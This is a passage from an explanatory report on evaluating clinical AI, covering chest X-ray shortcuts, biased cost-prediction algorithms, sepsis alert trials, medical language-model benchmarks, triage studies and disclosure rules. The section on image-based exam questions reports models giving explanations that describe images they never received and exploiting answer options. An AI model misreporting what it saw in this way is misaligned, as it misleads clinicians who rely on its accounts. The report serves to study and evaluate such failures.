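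A network could use the same shortcut only if it could tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained one to do this, and it identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error. The researchers later worked out that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's system stored images with light and dark reversed.

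Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia models exploit such clues by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

| Pneumonia in the training set: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new images from these two | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

When the hospital was a stronger clue to the diagnosis, the model scored better in internal tests but tended to do worse at other hospitals. The figures in the last column are rough because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The trend in the middle column is firm, and it is more worrying for a buyer because a supplier's internal test would have favoured the worst model.

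Nobody hid the problem, but it was hard to detect because the network's almost seven million parameters were unreadable and the usual test used images from the same source as the training set. A heat map exposed the metal token but was less helpful with other clues to the hospital. On average, 36 of the 49 squares in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so there was no single bright patch for a radiologist to question. Testing at another hospital revealed the loss of accuracy without anyone having to know its cause, though knowing about the tokens would help an engineer repair the model.

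Testing a model at other hospitals can also miss faults. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many of the NIH's images labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead. Because hospitals everywhere use such tubes, the network could pass an external test and then miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. The sepsis model's reliance on antibiotics is the same fault, and the remedy for both is to test on patients who have not yet been treated. A heat map might reveal the reliance on tubes faster than such a test, since a tube occupies a particular place in the image.

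A model's performance can change over time even within one hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a model to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays from the first year of the pandemic. Its AUROC was 0.76 on patients from that dataset and 0.67 on another of the institution's datasets, which ran almost a year longer.

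### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems use algorithms to pick out patients who will need a lot of care, so that they can offer them extra help. They want to know how ill a patient will be, but an algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 predicted how much the patient's care would cost, which is easier to find in the records. Testing at more hospitals would not have exposed this fault, because the algorithm was predicting the wrong thing.

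Cost usually rises with illness, but it also depends on whether people get treatment. Suppose a programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000 a year. Each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending in one group of patients, but only $1,600 in another group, whose members find it harder to see a doctor. Patients in the first group qualify with four illnesses, while those in the second need five. Even if the algorithm predicts every patient's cost exactly, the programme can reject someone who is as sick as a patient it admits.

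Obermeyer's team found that an algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were because less money had been spent on their care than on white patients' care. Less had been spent because Black patients had less access to care. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, removing the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) adds that the team later developed a fairer and more accurate version. It also notes the team's warning that they had studied one algorithm at one academic hospital and that results might differ elsewhere.

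The fault stayed hidden because the obvious test compares predicted costs with actual costs, and the algorithm did well on it. Explaining a particular score would probably not have helped, because the explanation might have listed few hospital visits as the reason for a low risk. That looks reasonable to a doctor who doesn't know why the patient rarely came. Someone did need to know that the algorithm predicted costs, but the documentation could state that in one sentence without explaining the algorithm's internal workings.

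*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this kind of fault label bias, and suggests that reviewers ask whether the target is a suitable stand-in for patients' health or needs. A profile that included the answer, and reported how ill the patients in each racial group were at the same score, would have revealed the problem. Overall accuracy figures would not have revealed it, however many hospitals reported them, if they all measured accuracy against cost.

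### Whose job was it to check?

The suppliers of these tools could test them only on the records they had. Hospitals could have tested them on their own patients but often assumed that the supplier had done the testing. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls the result an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody clearly has the job of validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system. Her cases include the sepsis model, the cost algorithm and a programme in Thailand that screened patients for diabetic eye disease. She claims that organisations often fail to assign or carry out these duties, not that there is no law on the subject.

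Her diagnosis fits the sepsis model well. Epic's customers apparently had the formula, the inputs and their own patients' records, which is more than most buyers of an opaque model get. Even so, it took researchers at one of those hospitals to publish a result that any of the others could have found. Her diagnosis fits the cost algorithm less well, because a hospital that monitored its accuracy would still have been measuring the wrong outcome.

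### Trials that measured what happened to patients

A tool with a poor AUROC may still be useful. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a trial of Epic's sepsis warning that MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran in its emergency department before Epic released the second version. The trial randomly assigned patients to standard care or to care in which the warning appeared in the record and notified a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, gives the results for the 598 patients who had sepsis. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours with standard care, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks was 24.1 with the warning and 22.5 with standard care.

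This result doesn't necessarily contradict Kamran's 0.47, because the two studies tested different things. Kamran's team tested whether the score could identify sepsis before a doctor suspected it. A warning that only confirms a doctor's suspicion can still speed up treatment if it prompts a pharmacist to prepare the drug. The trial also took place in an emergency department, where sepsis is easier to predict than on the wards. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the score and how much from the pharmacist, and another hospital that copied only the alert might see no benefit.

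The same review describes a trial at a large hospital in Thailand whose model had an AUROC of 0.93. Alerts from the model raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The model had a much better score than Epic's but saved less time than Epic's did in Cleveland, probably because the Thai doctors were already fast. How much a warning helps a patient depends on how long the patient would otherwise have waited for treatment, and a hospital can measure that wait before it looks at any model.

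Neither trial was large enough to settle whether sepsis alerts save lives. The best-known evidence that they do concerns TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University. Among 6,877 patients at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that the quick responses were not randomly assigned. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest on well-staffed shifts, or for patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat, and those patients might have done better than the others even without an alert.

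## What do medical tests of language models show, and what do they miss?

A sepsis model produces one number for one purpose, and a hospital can compare that number with what later happens to the patient. A general-purpose language model is much harder to evaluate. People ask ChatGPT what a blood result means or whether a headache can wait until Monday, and doctors ask it to draft referral letters. Nobody can list all the questions in advance, and the answer is usually several paragraphs of advice that may be partly right and partly wrong. The model also has no fixed intended use, so nobody has decided which patients and errors a test should cover.

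Frequent updates add to the difficulty. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to its free users in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. By contrast, one medical study described below finished collecting data in October 2024 and was published in February 2026. By the time a journal reports a failure, most people may be using a different model, which may or may not have the same fault.

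### Exams and graded conversations

Researchers commonly test models' medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. Models now get nearly perfect scores on these exams, as Bean, Payne and colleagues note in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), so the scores no longer help a hospital choose between models. The questions are also easier than a patient's because someone has already picked out the relevant facts and the right answer is among the options.

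OpenAI's HealthBench uses realistic conversations instead. For each one, doctors list what a good answer should include and avoid, and another language model checks the answer against the list. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the original version had 48,000 criteria. The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

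The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the points available. Here is an invented rubric for a message from a woman with crushing chest pain.

| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Explains what might cause the pain | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks what medicines she takes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Uses plain language | 5 | 5 | 5 |
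| Total | 25 | 15 (60%) | 15 (60%) |

Both answers score 60%, but only the first tells her to call an ambulance. A real rubric could give that advice more weight. Even so, an average over thousands of criteria doesn't show how often a model leaves out the most important advice.

HealthBench Professional, a successor published in 2026, covers tasks that clinicians bring to a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores from its launch:

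| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

By July 2026 the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to the *HealthBench Professional* page of LLM Reference, a directory of models. The doctors were specialists in the relevant field with unlimited time and web access, so they were not a weak comparison. But the test compares only written replies, and a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark, say that about a third of the examples come from doctors who were trying to make models fail, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 40% of everyday answers are bad.

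These scores also depend heavily on the questions and the setup. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, but LLM Reference lists its score as 33.1 on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations from the original benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher in the clinicians' version of ChatGPT. OpenAI published HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, then revised them 19 days after the model's release because it had misconfigured the evaluation, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

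The most favourable recent result relies on doctors rather than an AI to grade the answers. OpenAI asked doctors to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and the internet but no AI, and a separate panel of doctors compared their answers with those of several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the doctors and the older models, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. This is good evidence about a model available to free users, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself and nobody observed what patients did after reading the answers.

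OpenAI also says that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with a suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months. A clinic would need to know the actual rates, because a 71% fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

### Answering without the picture

Many medical exam questions come with an image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested six models on questions from two medical journals, with and without the images. Without them, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*.

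A model can get some of these right honestly, because the text often describes the patient in detail. Gu and colleagues therefore picked out 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give about 20%. They then changed the options in various ways. GPT-5's results were:

| | With image | Without image |
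|---|---|---|
| Original options | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Same options in a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

A student who had the answers to 22% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about the same as the 37.7% (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.20 = 0.376). Some of the questions are on the public internet, so GPT-5 may have memorised them in training. The last row suggests that the usual wrong options also helped identify the right answer, since performance without the image fell to chance when they were replaced. With the image, the same replacement made the questions much easier. An exam score therefore depends a good deal on which wrong answers the examiners chose, while diagnosing a real patient involves no list of options.

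The evidence for an effect of reordering is less convincing. Scores moved by only eight questions in one direction and ten in the other, which could be chance. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the increase could be chance.

In a further test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which then became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But GPT-5 evidently used the new image about half the time, because a model that ignored the new images would have repeated its old answers and got almost every altered question wrong. The replacement images may also have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues concede.

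Without the images, the older GPT-4o answered only 3.4% of the 175 questions correctly, because it usually refused to answer. In a hospital, refusing to interpret a missing scan is much better than guessing, but a refusal and a wrong guess both score zero on the exam. Gu and colleagues also found explanations that described features of an image the model had never received.

Newer models did modestly better than older ones, even on the altered tests. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the study gives hospitals a reason to run the same checks on GPT-6 Astra but doesn't show that Astra would fail them.

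### When the patient asks the questions

An exam question supplies the facts that a patient would have to think of mentioning. Bean and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people have to supply those facts themselves. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each a written scenario to act out, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

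The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
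| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds were 1.76 times as high for participants without one, which works out to a little under half of cases. Using a model made no significant difference to the choice of action, which about 43% of all participants got right.

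The average drops from 95% in the first row of the table to 69% in the second, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more. The larger drop, from 69% to under 34.5%, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right, so participants had to choose among them. Of the conditions in their final answers, 39% were right, which is little better than choosing at random from the model's suggestions.

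The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual tests, did not predict these results. The models did well on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57% of the time, and their results varied far less than those of real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either always right or always wrong across ten attempts. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients will probably overestimate how much it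 helps.

The experiment could understate or overstate how well real patients would do. People acting out a headache can't check whether their neck is stiff, and may put less effort into a conversation than someone who is frightened. But they were calmer than a real patient might be. All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. If GPT-5.5 Instant asks for missing information more often, as OpenAI's panel found, users should leave out less of what the model needs, but that wouldn't necessarily help them choose between its suggestions.

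### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

When a clinician uses a model, the facts it needs are already in the medical record. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reads this record during each visit. When the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the record to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but must read a red one before continuing. The clinician always makes the final decision.

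*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had an AI decision-support tool with visits to clinicians who didn't. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, and about half of the clinicians had the tool. Independent doctors then looked for errors in the visit records.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
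|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The two columns together give the approximate error rates. Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits is a reduction of 5.5 percentage points. If that is 16% of the original rate, the rate fell from about 35% to about 29% with the tool. The same calculation for treatment errors gives a fall from about 55% to 48%. The benefit is substantial, but by the reviewers' standard nearly half of the visits with the tool still involved a treatment error.

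This is stronger evidence than an exam score, because the patients were real and the clinicians were doing their normal work. Clinicians with the tool also seemed to learn from it, as the share of their visits that initially triggered a red signal fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Patient safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

The evidence that patients got healthier is much weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The reviewers also judged care from the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. Fuller notes might explain part of the large improvement in history-taking, but they are less likely to explain the fall in wrong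 diagnoses and inappropriate medicines.

Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, which is one reason to want the study repeated independently. The paper also provides evidence against relying on AI graders here. GPT-4.1's reviews of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, whereas the doctors' reviews showed 13%.

The results may not apply to a hospital in a richer country. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Specialists make different mistakes and might gain less. Penda had tried simpler methods first. A set of readable decision rules, together with other efforts to improve quality, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but the rules covered only some common conditions.

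A tool's benefit also depends on how a clinic introduces it. Clinicians had to press a button to consult an earlier version of AI Consult, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The benefit of the new version grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. In some earlier studies that Bean and colleagues cite, doctors with AI help did little or no better than doctors without it, and worse than the AI alone. In a 2026 experiment with 46 physicians, described earlier, the gain from AI help was larger, but supporting citations led physicians to accept wrong advice.

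GPT-4o was already outdated when the Penda study appeared. The clinics can switch to a newer model without rebuilding the tool, and a better model may well help more. But they would have to check that the new model doesn't trigger so many red signals that clinicians stop reading them.

### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for the public's health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it that month for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine*. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The product appeared to run on a version of gpt-5-mini.

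The researchers described 30 medical problems, each with and without measurements such as blood test results, to make 60 cases. They sent each case to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the advice, such as one playing down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three doctors had decided the right answers.

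The best-known result is that ChatGPT Health chose too low a level of care in 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from only two medical problems, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). The researchers also tested four classic emergencies separately.

| Emergency | Answers that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
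| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

The first four rows give 33 of 64, or 52%. Adding the last row makes it 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses an emergency in use, because the researchers chose the mix of cases and 16 versions of one asthma attack are not equivalent to 16 patients. The separate rows are more useful because they show that ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but underestimated an asthma attack that was getting worse. The patient in that case, a man in half the versions and a woman in the rest, had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, a high carbon dioxide level suggested that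 the patient's breathing was starting to fail. ChatGPT Health often treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

Among patients who could safely have stayed at home, it also sent 65% to a doctor, and 95% when the message contained no measurements. Patients' race and sex made no statistically significant difference to its advice.

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis line to people at high risk of suicide. One of the most worrying results came from a case where the patient had thought of a specific method. ChatGPT Health showed the crisis line in all 16 conversations without test results and vital signs but in none of the 16 that included them, even though these measurements have no bearing on whether the patient needs the crisis line.

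*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a statement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, notes that they tested the product at a single point in time and that updates may change the results. OpenAI told the British doctors' magazine Pulse that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continuously updates it.

That reply can be partly checked. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same 60 cases on six newer or larger models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers kept the medical facts the same but varied the wording of the message and how the model had to answer. The last column covers the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

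| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | One letter with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original test | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| A patient's own style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| A patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The overall score hardly changes, but the emergency figure triples. Every free-text answer counted as too low in the last row advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as graders. They had to assign each plan a letter and often chose C, which meant care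 within 24 to 48 hours.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the patient does next. Someone with a meter could be on the way to hospital in ten minutes, while someone without one might read only the first line. Of the free-text answers to patients' own wording, 60% made the advice depend on information the model didn't have and 37% asked a question, but the test ended before anyone could reply. A doctor considered two of the disputed answers appropriate, but reviewed only those two.

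Given the original wording and required to answer with a letter, all six models sent the asthma patient to the emergency department every time when the case included measurements. In the same format, ChatGPT Health had usually told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This points to a real weakness in the January product that the test's format alone doesn't explain, though the comparison used only one of the 16 versions of the case. The evidence from the version without measurements is less clear, because the six models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 attempts and the reviewing doctor doubted that it was the only defensible answer.

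An earlier experiment by the same team had suggested the opposite. In a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0 to 25, while both Claude models were right every time in either format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that natural conversation improves performance, but withdrew that general claim after the larger replication. They also acknowledge that changing the format may change the advice itself as well as its score. They tested the models directly, not through ChatGPT Health, and GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra have been released since.

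### A profile for drafting triage advice

Suppose a clinic wants GPT-5.4 to read messages from adult patients and draft replies telling each patient how soon they should be seen. A nurse will check every draft before it goes out. The evidence above gives the clinic a partial profile of the model's capabilities and limitations.

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts usually suggest an acceptable level of urgency | Established for written cases | GPT-5.4 was right in 79% to 86% of 60 cases, depending on format (Fraile Navarro and colleagues) |
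| Measurements make the advice more accurate | Established for written cases | In free text, six models averaged 85% with measurements and 73% without |
| Models in general miss half of emergencies | Contradicted | The rate ranged from 17% to 50% with the format, on two medical problems |
| Letting the model answer freely makes triage more accurate | Contradicted as a general rule | It helped in one experiment and hurt in the larger one |
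| High exam scores mean that patients will make good decisions | Contradicted for three models from 2024 | Bean and colleagues |
| Nurses will correct drafts that are not urgent enough | Untested in these studies | |
| Follow-up questions lead patients to the right care | Untested in these studies | |
| The clinic's own patients will be healthier | Untested in these studies | |

The clinic can improve the drafts with a simple change to the prompt. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon someone needed to see the patient, it gave acceptable answers in 88% of cases, though they ran this test only once.

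The nurse's check matters more. Suppose that a nurse working alone underestimates 5% of emergencies. If the drafts underestimate a share *m* of emergencies and she corrects a share *c* of those drafts, the patients still at risk are

m × (1 − c)

If the nurse never makes a good draft worse, the new arrangement is at least as safe as the nurse alone when *c* is at least 1 − 5% ÷ *m*. She must correct 71% of the bad drafts if *m* is 17%, and 90% if *m* is 50%. Either figure may be hard to reach, since automation bias misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier. Reading a message is a different task, so the clinic would have to measure *c* with its own nurses. It could ask them to record their own judgement before they see the draft.

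*m* is also uncertain, because it comes from two medical problems that the researchers chose for their difficulty. If most of the clinic's emergencies are strokes and severe allergic reactions, *m* may be far lower. The clinic could estimate *m* by running GPT-5.4 on past messages from patients whose diagnoses it now knows. If 2 in 100 messages describe an emergency, it would need about 15,000 messages to include 300 emergencies. If the drafts missed none of those 300, that would support a claim that they miss fewer than 1% of emergencies.

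Past messages can't show how a patient would have answered a follow-up question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model gets the same facts if it asks for them. A clinic could do this with a few dozen cases and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

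## What must be disclosed about a model, and how much is?

A clinic can run a model on the clinic's past messages to learn how it handles them. This won't show which patients' records the developer used for training, which of the developer's earlier tests went badly, or what changed in the last update. Only the developer knows these things, so it has to supply part of any capability and limitation profile. Researchers have designed documents for this purpose, and some laws require developers to disclose the information these documents call for.

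### Model cards and facts labels

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *model card* in 2019, a short document that accompanies a trained model. In it, the developer names the version, lists the uses it intends and those it advises against, describes the training and test data, and reports test results. Mitchell's team wanted developers to report results separately for each relevant group of people, and for combinations such as older women, because an overall figure can hide a failure for a particular group.

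The *model facts label*, which Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published in 2020, is a one-page summary of a model for doctors. Their example, for Duke's own sepsis model, listed the outcome the model predicts, the patients it is for, where and when the training data came from, and how well the model did in tests, followed by directions and warnings. The type of model, a recurrent neural network, took up a single line. An accurate label for Epic's first sepsis model would have included the company's disputed definition of sepsis.

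Neither document explains how a model computes its outputs. A developer can complete a facts label for a network that nobody understands if someone has run the tests.

### What a hospital can learn from the GPT-6 Astra system card

Developers of large language models publish *system cards*, which are much longer than Duke's label. A system card describes the tests that the developer ran before releasing a model, including tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Duke's label covers one tool for one purpose in one hospital, whereas a system card has to serve everyone who might use the model, whatever their purpose.

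OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra includes results on HealthBench, the company's set of graded health conversations. A hospital could use the card when considering whether to have Astra draft replies to patients.

| The hospital's question | Does the card help? |
|---|---|
| How good are the model's answers in graded health conversations? | Yes, through the HealthBench results |
| Are those results final? | Partly: the change log shows that OpenAI corrected them 19 days after release |
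| How often does the model leave out the most important advice? | An average score can't show this |
| How often is it wrong about this hospital's patients? | No, the hospital has to test it on them |
| Does it perform as well inside this hospital's records software? | No, because the surrounding software can change the result |
| Will nurses catch its mistakes? | No, only a test with nurses can measure this |

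The correction is a good reason to keep a dated copy of the card and check it again, since a hospital that read it only at release would have the wrong figures on file. But OpenAI recorded the change openly, which many suppliers of medical software don't do.

No developer could answer the questions in the last three rows for every hospital, so OpenAI isn't to blame for those rows. Someone therefore has to write a second document for each use. A company that builds a triage product on Astra is in the best position to write that document.

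### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making a profile compulsory. Article 13 covers *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes most medical devices that use AI. The provider must design the system so that it is "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that state

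- the intended purpose,
- the level of accuracy, how the provider measured it, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it,
- the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse,
- where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people and what data it needs, and
- how people should oversee and maintain it.

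This is nearly the list that Mitchell's team proposed. Some legal scholars also read the phrase about interpreting a model's output as a duty to explain the model. The text doesn't settle the matter, but it limits the requirement for technical features that help explain an output to cases "where applicable". A readable model that nobody had tested could not comply, but a neural network with thorough test results probably could.

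European hospitals can't yet rely on Article 13. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to a list of sensitive uses, including emergency triage and credit scoring, for which the duties would otherwise have begun in August 2026. The second applies to AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. In the meantime, the EU's older medical device rules still require makers to state a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks.

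Prince and Savulescu also cite Article 86, which they describe as giving people a right to an explanation of the role that a black-box system played in a decision about them. The right is narrower than they describe, because it covers only decisions that are based on the listed sensitive uses and significantly affect the person. A patient in an emergency department could invoke it if a triage system put her at the back of the queue, but a patient whose X-ray was misread by an ordinary AI medical device probably couldn't. Even in triage, the hospital would have to explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not the network's calculation.

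### When does the FDA review a tool?

In the United States, a tool's opacity can determine whether it is reviewed before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category. To be excluded, software must give its recommendations to health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

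A model whose reasons nobody can review has trouble meeting that last condition, so American law tends to send it to the FDA for review rather than ban it. In 2022 guidance, the FDA suggested that developers could meet the condition partly by describing in plain language the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. Much of this belongs to a profile, so the agency did not clearly separate understanding a mechanism from knowing how well it works. It relaxed the guidance in January 2026, saying for example that it would not enforce the device rules against software merely for offering a single recommendation when only one makes clinical sense.

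In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI that counts as a medical device should submit to the agency and tell users. It recommended describing how the maker developed and tested the model, how it performs for different groups of patients, and its known limitations. It gave a model card as an example format. FDA guidance is not binding, and a maker can propose another way to satisfy the law.

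The FDA never reviews many of the tools inside hospital records software, including risk scores of the kind that caused trouble in Michigan. For a short time, a different agency required suppliers to publish profiles of these tools.

### A label that lasted less than two years

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health records software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that more than 96% of hospitals use it. ONC (2024) added requirements for decision support in a rule known as HTI-1, to give clinicians the same basic information about every algorithm so that they could judge whether it was fair,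 valid, effective and safe.

From January 2025, a developer whose certified software offered a predictive tool had to show users 31 *source attributes*. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them, these covered

- who built the tool and who paid for it,
- its intended use and the patients it was for,
- its known risks and limits,
- the data it had learned from,
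- how the developer had validated it and how well it performed, and
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The rule required them to disclose a nearly full profile of each model, though not to explain how it worked. This was the most detailed disclosure requirement of its kind in American healthcare.

In December 2025 the same office proposed to scrap the requirement, and it has now done so. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), or HTI-5, appeared in the official register on 28 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes the duties to support source attributes, give access to them and manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

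ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification requirements but removed only 14. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the office received more than 6,400 comments, including a letter from the American Hospital Association asking it to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the comments on the label opposed removing it, but ONC still removed it.

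### Was nobody reading it?

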